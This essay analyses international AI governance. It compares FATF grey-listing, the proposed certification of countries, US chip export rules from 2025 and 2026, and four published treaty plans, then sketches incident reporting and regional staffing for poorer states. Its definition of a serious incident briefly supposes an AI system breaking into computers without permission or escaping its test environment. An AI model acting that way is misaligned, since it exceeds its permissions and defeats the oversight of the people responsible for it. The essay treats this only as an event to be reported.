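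The estimate for α was −7.6, meaning that foreign capital inflows fell by 7.6 percent of GDP, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.6 to 10.5 percent. A country with a yearly GDP of $20 billion produces about $5 billion a quarter, so it would receive $380 million less foreign capital per quarter. Direct investment, purchases of stocks and bonds, and other flows such as bank loans each fell by roughly 3 to 3.6 percent.

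The 7.6 percent figure is a rough estimate. Listing periods make up only about 0.7 percent of the observations, and the effect shrinks to 4.8 percent if the window covers just one quarter on either side of the listing. Lasso also can't control for something missing from the data, such as a banking scandal that alarmed both investors and evaluators.

*Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), a study for the Inter-American Development Bank, found a much smaller fall of 1.3 to 2.6 percent of quarterly GDP, or $65 million to $130 million in the same example. It also compared flows immediately before and after the FATF published its decisions, and found a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. Its figures deliberately leave out whatever banks had already done during the evaluation, so the full cost could be higher. Some older studies found no consistent effect. The safest conclusion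 is probably that listing reduces inflows by an amount a finance minister would notice.

### Few authors, paper compliance and poor countries

None of the nineteen places on the grey list in February 2021 was a member of the FATF, so the system can look like a club that punishes outsiders. Two members, Türkiye and South Africa, were on the list later. The FATF has begun to invite non-members to take part as guests, and Jamaica and Nigeria have joined Kenya in doing so, according to NUP (2026), a briefing from a university in Cyprus. This helps a little, but guests aren't members, and the recommendations they have to follow were written before they were invited.

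A more damaging criticism is that countries pass the laws and change little else. Lagarda and Verastegui cite Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues, who argue that listing can trap developing economies in cycles of superficial compliance that still cost them money. Lagarda and Verastegui also say their results show pressure on governments, not a reduction in money laundering. The FATF's new round of evaluations, which began with Belgium and Malaysia, gives more weight to results. That is the right correction, but a poor country will find it harder to produce results than to pass a law.

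The drop in inflows occurred mainly in emerging and developing economies, and only 40 to 70 percent of it reversed after a country left the list. Banks close accounts faster than they reopen them, so inflows can stay low even after a government completes its action plan. Other research links grey-listing to lower aid and less lending from development banks. A country listed for having too few investigators could therefore lose money it needed to hire more.

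### A proposal to certify countries for AI

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, took the FATF and the UN agencies for aviation and shipping as models for AI. They would not have an international body license AI companies. It would judge whether each country regulates its own companies well enough. The proposal works like this:

1. Countries with advanced AI industries set up regulators at home and agree with other countries on minimum standards.
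2. A new International AI Organization certifies countries whose laws meet the standards and whose regulators can enforce them.
3. Participating countries refuse to import products if an uncertified country supplied any of the AI behind them.
4. They can also refuse to export advanced chips and other inputs to uncertified countries.
5. In a stronger version, a country must adopt both trade rules to earn its own certificate.

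Trager and colleagues suggest that the standards might require licenses for frontier models trained with more than about 10²⁴ operations, for companies that train large models, and for data centers with more than about 1,000 advanced chips.

The fifth step makes the agreement easier to enforce. Punishing a country that breaks an agreement normally requires others to accept lost trade and a diplomatic quarrel, and each would rather leave that to someone else. If trade limits are already in every member's law, punishment happens automatically, and governments would have to act together to avoid it. Trager and colleagues acknowledge the danger that a country with a large market could leave and lead the others to leave too.

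Their proposal also makes more allowance for poor states than the grey list does. A country that couldn't afford its own inspectors could ask the organization to monitor its AI companies, while its own courts imposed any penalties. Aviation offers a precedent for combining pressure with help. After a 2016 audit found a significant safety concern in Kyrgyzstan, experts from Georgia, Türkiye, Ukraine and the United States trained staff there, and the country resolved the concern.

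The import rule would be hard to enforce. A customs laboratory can find a banned coolant in a refrigerator, but no test of a shirt can show whether the factory designed it with an uncertified model. Software doesn't pass through customs. Trager and colleagues accept that trade controls would have to evolve to deal with software, but they considerably understate how much.

The larger problem is that the threat works best against the countries that matter least for frontier testing. The biggest financial centers backed the FATF from the start, but the US government has told the Security Council that it opposes global governance of AI. If the US stayed out of a similar arrangement for AI, members would have to give up American models or exempt them, and an exemption would defeat most of the purpose. The EU might be able to insist on conditions for its own market, but it is hard to imagine Kenya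 or Chile doing without both American and Chinese AI.

Trager and colleagues wanted governments to agree on the organization's structure within six months of a global summit. There have been four summits since, and the organization doesn't exist. Later writers have continued to make the comparison. Harack (2024), in *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification*, presented the idea again as a defense against a regulatory "race to the bottom". *Beyond Training* (2026) examined three existing systems as models for supervising how people use AI, and concluded that the money-laundering regime was the closest in structure.

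The comparison with money laundering fits hosted models well, since a cloud company can monitor its customers much as a bank can, but it doesn't fit open-weight models. Running a model on someone's own computer is more like using cash, because no company in between can monitor the use.

### The diffusion rule of January 2025

Chips are much easier to control than software. On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule on exports of advanced AI chips, usually called the diffusion rule. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* summarizes the three groups into which the rule divided the world. Eighteen allies, including Australia, Britain, France, Japan and South Korea, were exempt. About 120 countries faced caps. Adversaries such as China, Iran, North Korea and Russia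 could not buy the chips at all.

For the countries in the middle, the rule offered rewards as well as limits. The White House said at the time that a capped country could normally buy up to about 50,000 advanced chips, and that a government could double its cap by aligning its export controls and technology security with America's. Companies could buy more if they met security conditions for their data centers. This gave the United States leverage to promote one safety measure, the security of model weights, because the rule also restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models. The rule did not address model testing or incident reporting.

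BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) justified the rule partly by the danger that AI could help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons. It also cited an American law under which national security requires the United States to keep its technological lead. Other governments suspect a mix of safety and advantage, and the text gave both as reasons.

Seventeen of the EU's 27 members, including Poland and Portugal, were in the capped group. The European Commission expressed concern the same day, arguing that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. In May 2025, amid protests from industry and from American partners and allies, the new Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It isn't clear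 how much the foreign protests mattered, since American chipmakers were complaining too.

Companies didn't have to comply with most of the rule until 15 May 2025. Some of the security requirements for approved data center operators weren't due until January 2026, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). The rule ended before these requirements took effect, so nobody knows how many operators would have accepted the conditions.

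*The Open-Weight Paradox* is too hopeful in treating the rule as a sign that the US government was willing to make market access depend on verifiable compliance. The government was willing for only four months, and countries that protested did at least as well as any that had started to comply. The withdrawal left each government to negotiate its own access to chips. That same week, President Trump announced large AI deals with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which had both been in the capped group.

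### The rule of November 2026

BIS promised a replacement, and the next major rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It mainly targets remote access. Chinese companies that couldn't import the best American chips had been renting them in data centers elsewhere. Suppliers now need a license for any chips they know will go into a data center providing "significant" computing power to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold for "significant" is equivalent to about 760 H100 chips. Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a license or risk losing future exports.

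The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on to China. Trade figures make that worry reasonable for Malaysia at least. But buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. An American cloud company in Johor can therefore expand more easily than a Malaysian firm there, which will not help convince Malaysia that the controls are only about security.

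The new rule is a weaker tool for spreading AI safety than the diffusion rule, most of which it formally abolishes, including the control on model weights. In a press release, BIS (2026) says the new rule is meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions. That is a legitimate aim, and it could slow Chinese frontier developers, but the rule doesn't require Malaysia or Brazil to adopt any safety measure.

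Singapore shows the problem best. It has one of the world's most experienced AI safety institutes, signed the Norwegian-Finnish Call, and belongs to Pax Silica, the American-led chip group. The new license requirement still applies to it, as it does to Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia, which are members of China's World AI Cooperation Organization. A grey-listed country gets a list of failings to fix, but Singapore seems to have nothing comparable under the new rule. A better record on AI safety wouldn't help it.

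Foreign governments also have to guess what comes next. A company that planned a data center in Kuala Lumpur in January 2025 expected caps. By June it expected none, and by November 2026 it needed a license. BIS said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

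### Adoption, paperwork or another supplier

Governments respond to the FATF's grey list because their countries' banks need accounts with banks in New York, London or Frankfurt, which all watch the list. The local banks have almost no alternative. Governments also respond because the demands are public and have deadlines, and because they can usually meet them without anyone else's permission. When Mozambique finished its plan, the FATF took it off the list. The effect on money laundering itself remains uncertain.

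An AI version of the money-laundering regime would be more likely to produce paperwork. Evaluators of money-laundering controls can count prosecutions and seized assets, but they would find little to count in a country with a new law on testing frontier models and no frontier developer. Kenya's AI bill might have scored well on such an evaluation for its four risk tiers and new commissioner, although it set no minimum number of staff. Evaluators should instead check things that can visibly fail, such as whether a hospital's report of a dangerous AI error reaches someone who can act on it. In defending against misuse, most poor countries lack the staff more than the will, and threatening their market access would not train more people.

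Whether pressure sends a country to another supplier depends on what it wants to do with AI. There is no easy substitute for TSMC's chips for training large models, but a ministry that only wants to use AI can download Kimi K3 or rent it from a Chinese cloud company. Blablová's point that shifting American policy makes China look more predictable applies to chips as well. Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia joined the Chinese organization four months before the November rule, so the rule can't be why they joined. It may still give them less reason to agree to Washington's next request.

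Chip exports therefore give leverage over the fairly few countries that want to host large data centers, which are also the countries whose cooperation matters most for weight security. A license that required owners to guard model weights and allow outside inspection, with the same terms for American and local owners, would have a decent chance of changing how a data center in Johor operates. The diffusion rule came close to this for four months.

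## What a credible adoption plan contains, and how published plans compare

An adoption plan sets out which states adopt which safety measures, in what order, with what help and for what reasons. A chip license could make a data center in Johor safer, but it would not help a hospital in Lesotho or a developer in San Francisco, and a plan has to deal with all three. Of the many published proposals for international AI rules, four come close enough to an adoption plan to compare.

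### Nine tests for a plan

Summits, treaties and national bills have failed at different points, and most of those failures suggest something to check in a plan:

1. An official can tell whether a particular model or incident falls under the rule.
2. The plan names the states without which the measure fails.
3. The first step is possible now, has a date and makes the next step easier.
4. Someone has worked out how many people the measure needs and who will pay them.
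5. Every group of states has a reason to join, including those with no AI industry.
6. Somebody other than the government concerned can find out whether it is keeping its promise.
7. The plan covers what members do about states that stay out.
8. States that have to apply a rule can help to write and change it.
9. Members can change technical limits within months, without a new treaty.

The first two matter most. Governments can add a budget later, but they can build little on a rule that nobody can apply, or on a frontier testing rule that leaves out China. A plan that passes all nine could still fail, because a powerful government can refuse to take part.

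### Two plans that begin with the United States and China

In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten propose a "conditional AI safety treaty". National safety institutes would set a threshold for computing power and test each model above it several times during training, with access to its inner workings as well as its answers. A company could continue training such a model only while the institutes remained satisfied with it. If they found an unacceptable risk, member states would have to make sure the company stopped. Accredited private firms could audit the company's security and management. Cloud companies would report how much computing power each customer used, which would make large training runs harder to hide.

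Institutes would probably have to accept one another's results, because security rules may prevent one country's testers from accessing another country's models. Countries without their own testers could use regional institutes, an idea from earlier Oxford research.

The treaty leaves the threshold to the institutes, which is reasonable because any number soon goes out of date. Earlier proposals range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. A bigger gap is that the treaty doesn't explain how to decide whether to stop a company. It doesn't define an unacceptable risk, or explain what happens if the British institute finds one and the American institute doesn't. Better tests might prevent some of these disputes, but Britain's institute has said that current tests can't certify a system as safe.

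Scholefield and colleagues accept that the tests are immature. They would let institutes demand a "safety case", in which the company must argue, with evidence, that its risks stay below a set level. This puts the burden of proof on the company but leaves open who makes the final decision. They also expect that governments may not act until people have seen concrete harm, so they want incident reporting to start early to collect the evidence. Early reporting is the paper's most useful idea for adoption, because a government can start collecting reports without waiting for the United States or China.

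The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, wants to halt work on superintelligence, AI that surpasses people at every mental task. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at MIRI would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, less than a tenth of what OpenAI used to train GPT-4, released in 2023. People could keep using existing models.

Under the treaty described in MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the United States and China would form an Executive Council that decides unanimously. A technical body under the council would track chips, monitor data centers and update the limits. A medium-sized training run could go ahead only if American and Chinese inspectors on site both approved it, and the technical body could pause the run if the results were alarming.

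The treaty would also restrict research, for a mathematical reason. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take only 10²², the level at which monitoring begins, after

log(100) / log(3) ≈ 4.2 years.

A fixed limit on computing power would therefore stop working in about four years, and lowering it every year would eventually bring home computers under inspection. So Scher and colleagues would ban research that makes training much more efficient. This is logically consistent, but such a ban is far harder to define and check than a ban on large data centers.

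In a post on LessWrong, a web forum, the MIRI Technical Governance Team answered the common objection that a country outside the treaty could build superintelligence while the members wait. Under its plan, members would refuse to sell chips or chipmaking machines to outsiders and could ban imports of their AI services. Researchers who moved abroad to continue forbidden work would risk arrest. As a last resort, members could sabotage or bomb a data center. Poorer countries that joined would get technical help and time on the members' computing clusters, and the founders would pay much of the early cost of monitoring. The other three plans deal with outsiders in much less detail.

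The plan's worst failing is that it gives members other than the United States and China little say in decisions. They could recommend amendments, but the council would not have to adopt them, and an amendment would take effect once the United States and China agreed. If Malaysia joined, the rules could later change without its consent. To leave, it would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters. The council would also review whether an attack on a data center was justified. Since the council acts unanimously, either country could apparently block a finding against itself.

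Scher and colleagues reply that a small council can change the rules quickly, that it reflects where power lies, and that other states with influence over AI development could gain seats. The first point is good, but the possibility of gaining a seat won't reassure Brazil, because MIRI's summary describes the council as "initially and perhaps ultimately" made up of the two countries. In July 2026, Scher and colleagues still saw no political will for the treaty.

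### Two plans that begin with the excluded countries

Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh want a platform inside the United Nations, with a mandate from the General Assembly. Experts would discuss routine risks, and ministers or heads of government would discuss the most serious ones. Countries with leading developers would be responsible for assessing frontier models, and the people and countries affected would have a right to supervise. The platform could first publish assessments of each country's record, which would affect its reputation, and later add binding conventions. In an emergency, states could jointly suspend dangerous research or freeze its funding.

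The study has the most original ideas about finance. Development banks could set up AI funds and issue bonds, and creditors could forgive part of a country's debt if it met agreed targets for building AI capacity. Debt relief would give finance ministries a direct reason to care, which few AI proposals do. As described, though, it would reward a country for building AI capacity even if none of it went into safety.

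An appendix to the study lists 25 mechanisms, from early warning to dispute settlement, but gives no date or budget for any of them. A foreign minister who agreed with every page still wouldn't know what to do first. The missing order of steps is more serious because, as the study notes, international negotiations take years while AI changes by the month or even the week.

Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh would probably answer that governments should settle dates and budgets together, and that a timetable written in Beijing would look like another set of rules from outside. That is a fair answer, but it doesn't explain how a UN platform could suspend research at an American company while the US government rejects global governance of AI.

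Encode, a youth advocacy group, takes a much more practical approach. Podar, Baffour and colleagues, in *Bridging the International AI Governance Divide*, wrote for the rich governments going to the Paris summit of February 2025. The signatories come from Bangladesh, Ghana, India, Kenya, Lebanon, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and Uzbekistan, and a few co-authors are American. They set five objectives with deadlines:

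- safety institutes in developing countries, with a feasibility study in six months, funding proposals in a year and the first groundwork within two years
- a moratorium on lethal autonomous weapons, with a technical workshop in four months and a report in a year
- guidelines for AI projects in development, with drafts in six months and pilots in a year
- human rights assessments before governments or companies use an AI system, with findings in a year
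- tests for language and cultural bias, starting in three months, with results in a year

Existing institutes would also share their safety reports with developing countries before a system is released, and summit hosts would consult governments that hadn't attended. Both steps are cheap, and the early reports would be very useful to a health ministry choosing a chatbot.

The deadlines don't bind any particular government, and most are for a study or a report. More seriously, the plan leaves out what developing countries themselves should do. Podar and colleagues acknowledge this and promise to cover it in a later report. The omission was sensible for a paper aimed at summit hosts, but a safety institute in Accra needs a Ghanaian ministry that wants one and will keep paying its staff. Relying on donors is also risky. The plan asks for safety audits of AI projects by agencies such as USAID,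 which the US government closed in 2025.

### The four plans compared

| Test | Conditional treaty | MIRI's halt | UN-centered framework | Encode's report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear definition | Threshold left to institutes | Exact for computing power, loose for research | Mostly general aims | Clear tasks, few rules |
| States needed | United States, China | United States and China first, then chip suppliers and others | All UN members | Rich governments and their institutes |
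| Order of steps | Audits and incident reports first | Six stages, no dates | None | Deadlines from 3 to 24 months |
| Money and staff | No figures | Richer members share costs | Funds, bonds, debt relief; no sums | Funding proposals due in a year |
| Reasons to join | Trade and shared benefits discussed, but not in the treaty | Safety, computing time, fear of sanctions | Technology, finance, an equal voice | Help for poorer states, fewer regulatory gaps for richer ones |
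| Checks | Audits, chip tracking, inspections | Inspectors, intelligence services, whistleblowers | Public reviews | Mainly reports |
| Non-parties | Not covered | No chips, sanctions, force | Loss of reputation | Consultation after summits |
| Share in decisions | Mostly institutes | United States and China | All states | Consultation and joint design |
| Revision | Institutes change the threshold | Technical body, subject to veto; 30-day emergency changes | Regular review of standards | Not covered |

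MIRI's plan has the strongest checks but gives most members the least say. Every state has a voice in the UN-centered framework, which relies on little beyond reputation to enforce its rules. Strong checks and broad participation are probably hard to combine, because governments accept intrusive inspections more readily when they control the inspectors, and 193 governments can't all control them.

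MIRI's six stages are the best thought-out sequence of the four. They start with a joint declaration in which the United States and China promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals, banks or elections. The two countries then exchange confidential information every year about their most powerful systems, and later test ways to verify how each uses its chips, before either accepts a limit on training. Each stage would be useful even if the next never happened. The plan would be better still if it gave each task a date, as Encode does.

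### A few states first, or all of them

OpenAI called for a US-led global coalition on AI safety on the same day in September 2026 that Norway and Finland published their Call, according to *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety* (Ruberry, 2026). The case for starting with a few able states rests on speed, on where the developers are, and on how much harder verification becomes as a group grows. Two states have one relationship to verify. If every member checked every other, 20 states would have 190 relationships to verify and 193 states would have 18,528. A central inspectorate removes most of that burden, but only if all the members trust it.

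Trust may matter less between two rivals that can check each other. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that a workable pact would set shared warning signs and enforceable brakes without either country having to trust the other. For example, they could agree in advance on a test result that requires both to stop. Each would still need good evidence that the other had stopped.

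Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh object to rules made by "small cliques". They argue that once a few states have set the standards, states that join later pay more to comply and have almost no influence over the rules. The nuclear treaty shows how long resentment over such terms can last. If several small groups form, a company can also face separate American, Chinese and European standards.

Some countries inside the AI policy community also want universal talks. Singapore proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety in September. Its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, said it was too late to ask for a pause but that institutions able to set safeguards and standards would help (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*).

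Much of the dispute is about whether a small group would open its rules to change later. Starting small does little harm to the other countries if it would, but MIRI's council suggests it wouldn't. In that case, the other countries have good reason to demand a role in writing the rules from the start, even if that takes longer.

Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) warns that fast progress toward global rules may become politically possible only in a crisis. Governments would then probably use whatever draft already exists. A small group can write a draft sooner than a large one, but other governments would then have only days to judge a text they had never seen. Sending the draft to every UN member before a crisis would take almost no effort and could save weeks.

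A framework convention can combine the two approaches. States first agree on general duties and then add detailed protocols, which different groups of states can negotiate and join at different speeds. Legal scholars cited in *International Agreements on AI Safety* recommend listing the planned protocols from the start, with dates for negotiating them, so that the convention doesn't stop at general duties. For AI, every state could join a protocol on incident reports immediately, while the states with frontier developers negotiated one on testing.

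The weakness of this arrangement is that a powerful state can join the convention and refuse the protocol that matters, as the United States did when it joined the UN climate convention but never ratified the Kyoto Protocol. The arrangement would still be better than making either group wait for the other. But states outside the testing talks should get a vote on any duty that will later apply to them.

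### Incident reports and recognized tests in three kinds of state

The following example applies two measures to three imaginary states: one with frontier developers, one with large data centers but no such developers, and one whose entire AI staff is five people in a technology ministry.

The plan requires members to report serious incidents to one another within 72 hours. The Strategic Foresight Group, an Indian research institute, recommended the same deadline in July, according to Free Press Journal's *Strategic Foresight Group Unveils AI Report, Calls For Global Rules On Frontier*. An incident is serious if an AI system contributes to a death, gives real help toward a weapon of mass destruction, breaks into a computer system without permission or escapes its test environment, or if someone steals a frontier model's weights. Members report lesser failures, such as a chatbot's wrong advice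 on benefits, on a short form every three months.

A recognized test is a check on a model before its release that one member carries out and the others accept. It must cover an agreed minimum set of dangers, and the tester must publish a summary. An institute in a second country must repeat a sample of the tests, so that one lenient authority can't approve a model for every member.

| Period | State with frontier developers | State with large data centers | State with a five-person AI unit |
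|---|---|---|---|
| Months 1–6 | Orders developers to report serious incidents; names an office to receive the reports | Registers large data centers and a contact at each | Names one contact person; gives hospitals, banks and telephone companies the short form |
| Months 7–12 | Tries the minimum tests on one new model | Requires operators to report theft of weights | Sends its first reports to a regional center; supplies test questions in local languages |
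| Year 2 | Makes the tests a legal condition of release | Lets operators host new frontier models only if they have passed a recognized test | Buys only models with a recognized test and a local-language test |
| Year 3 | Accepts repeat tests by another member | Accepts security inspections | Takes part in the first full review |

The unit of five could manage this if the number of reports stayed low. At 40 reports a month and two hours each, the work would take 80 hours, or half of one person's time. At 400 reports a month, it would take all five people and leave nobody to advise ministries on what to buy. The regional center should therefore filter out the routine reports and send back only those that need a decision in the country.

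Each state also gets something in return. The developers' home state learns about failures abroad that its companies can't see, and those companies pass one set of tests instead of several. The data-center state should get chip licenses on the same terms as American-owned sites. The small state gets warnings, test results before a model's release and money for two of its five posts. If the money doesn't arrive, the small state has no reporting duties until it does, much as the ozone treaty protects poor members that don't receive promised help.

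Inspectors could check the reporting system at little cost by sending each country's contact person an unannounced dummy report once or twice a year and publishing how long the answer took. A government that had passed a good law but hired no one to carry it out would fail the first test.

States that didn't join would still receive urgent warnings, because an attack on their hospitals could spread to members. They wouldn't get funding or a vote, and members wouldn't allow frontier developers to store unreleased model weights in those states.

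Members would review the minimum tests every six months. Earlier proposals for reviewing thresholds range from every couple of months to once a year. The technical staff could also make emergency changes that last 30 days, an idea from MIRI's treaty. A permanent change would need a majority of the states with frontier developers and a majority of the rest. With only the United States and China in the first group, each could veto any permanent change. That is a drawback, but neither country is likely to join without a veto.

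The example is weakest in the second year, when the state with frontier developers must legally require testing. The present US government is unlikely to do that. It has accepted a narrow deal with China on AI incidents, so the reporting half of the plan has better prospects. The testing half could start with volunteers, such as the developers that signed the Paris declaration. Recognition by other members would then mean less, because a company could withdraw whenever a test went badly.

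### A hundred national teams or six regional centers

If 100 developing countries need people to handle the reports and run local tests, each could hire a team of ten, or they could share six regional centers with 60 staff each. As an illustration, a national official might cost $40,000 a year on average and a regional specialist $90,000. The specialist's figure is higher because the centers would have to recruit internationally.

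| Arrangement | Staff | Yearly salaries |
|---|---|---|
| 100 national teams of ten | 1,000 | $40.0 million |
| Six regional centers of sixty | 360 | $32.4 million |
| Six regional centers, plus two officials in each of the 100 countries | 560 | $40.4 million |

The centers need 64 percent fewer people but spend only 19 percent less on salaries. The saving would disappear if their average pay rose to about $111,000 ($40 million divided by 360). If specialists cost the same $40,000 as national officials, the centers' salaries would total only $14.4 million. The saving therefore depends mostly on how much the centers must pay to attract good staff.

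Offices, computing time and travel might double any of these figures. Even then, the third arrangement would cost about $81 million a year, and the $3 billion that the UN Secretary-General wants for AI capacity could fund it for 37 years.

Cost aside, a center with 60 staff can employ a biologist, several security engineers and speakers of a dozen languages, while a team of ten would have to do without most of them. But each center would serve about 17 countries, with fewer than four staff for each, and it couldn't order a hospital in any of them to stop using a dangerous product. Only national officials can do that, so the centers alone wouldn't be enough.

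The third arrangement gives each country two such officials for almost the same price as the national teams, but a center that paid more than twice what a ministry pays would draw away the ministry's best people. Two-year postings with a guaranteed job at home would help, and Podar and colleagues propose similar fellowships at existing institutes. The countries in each region would also have to agree on a host and a budget, and the delays to ASEAN's network suggest this could take a year or more.

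Countries needn't all make the same choice between building a national team and relying on a regional center. Nigeria and Indonesia have large populations, many languages and their own regulators, so a national team of ten or considerably more would make sense in each. Lesotho would get more from two officials and a good regional center than from a team that size.
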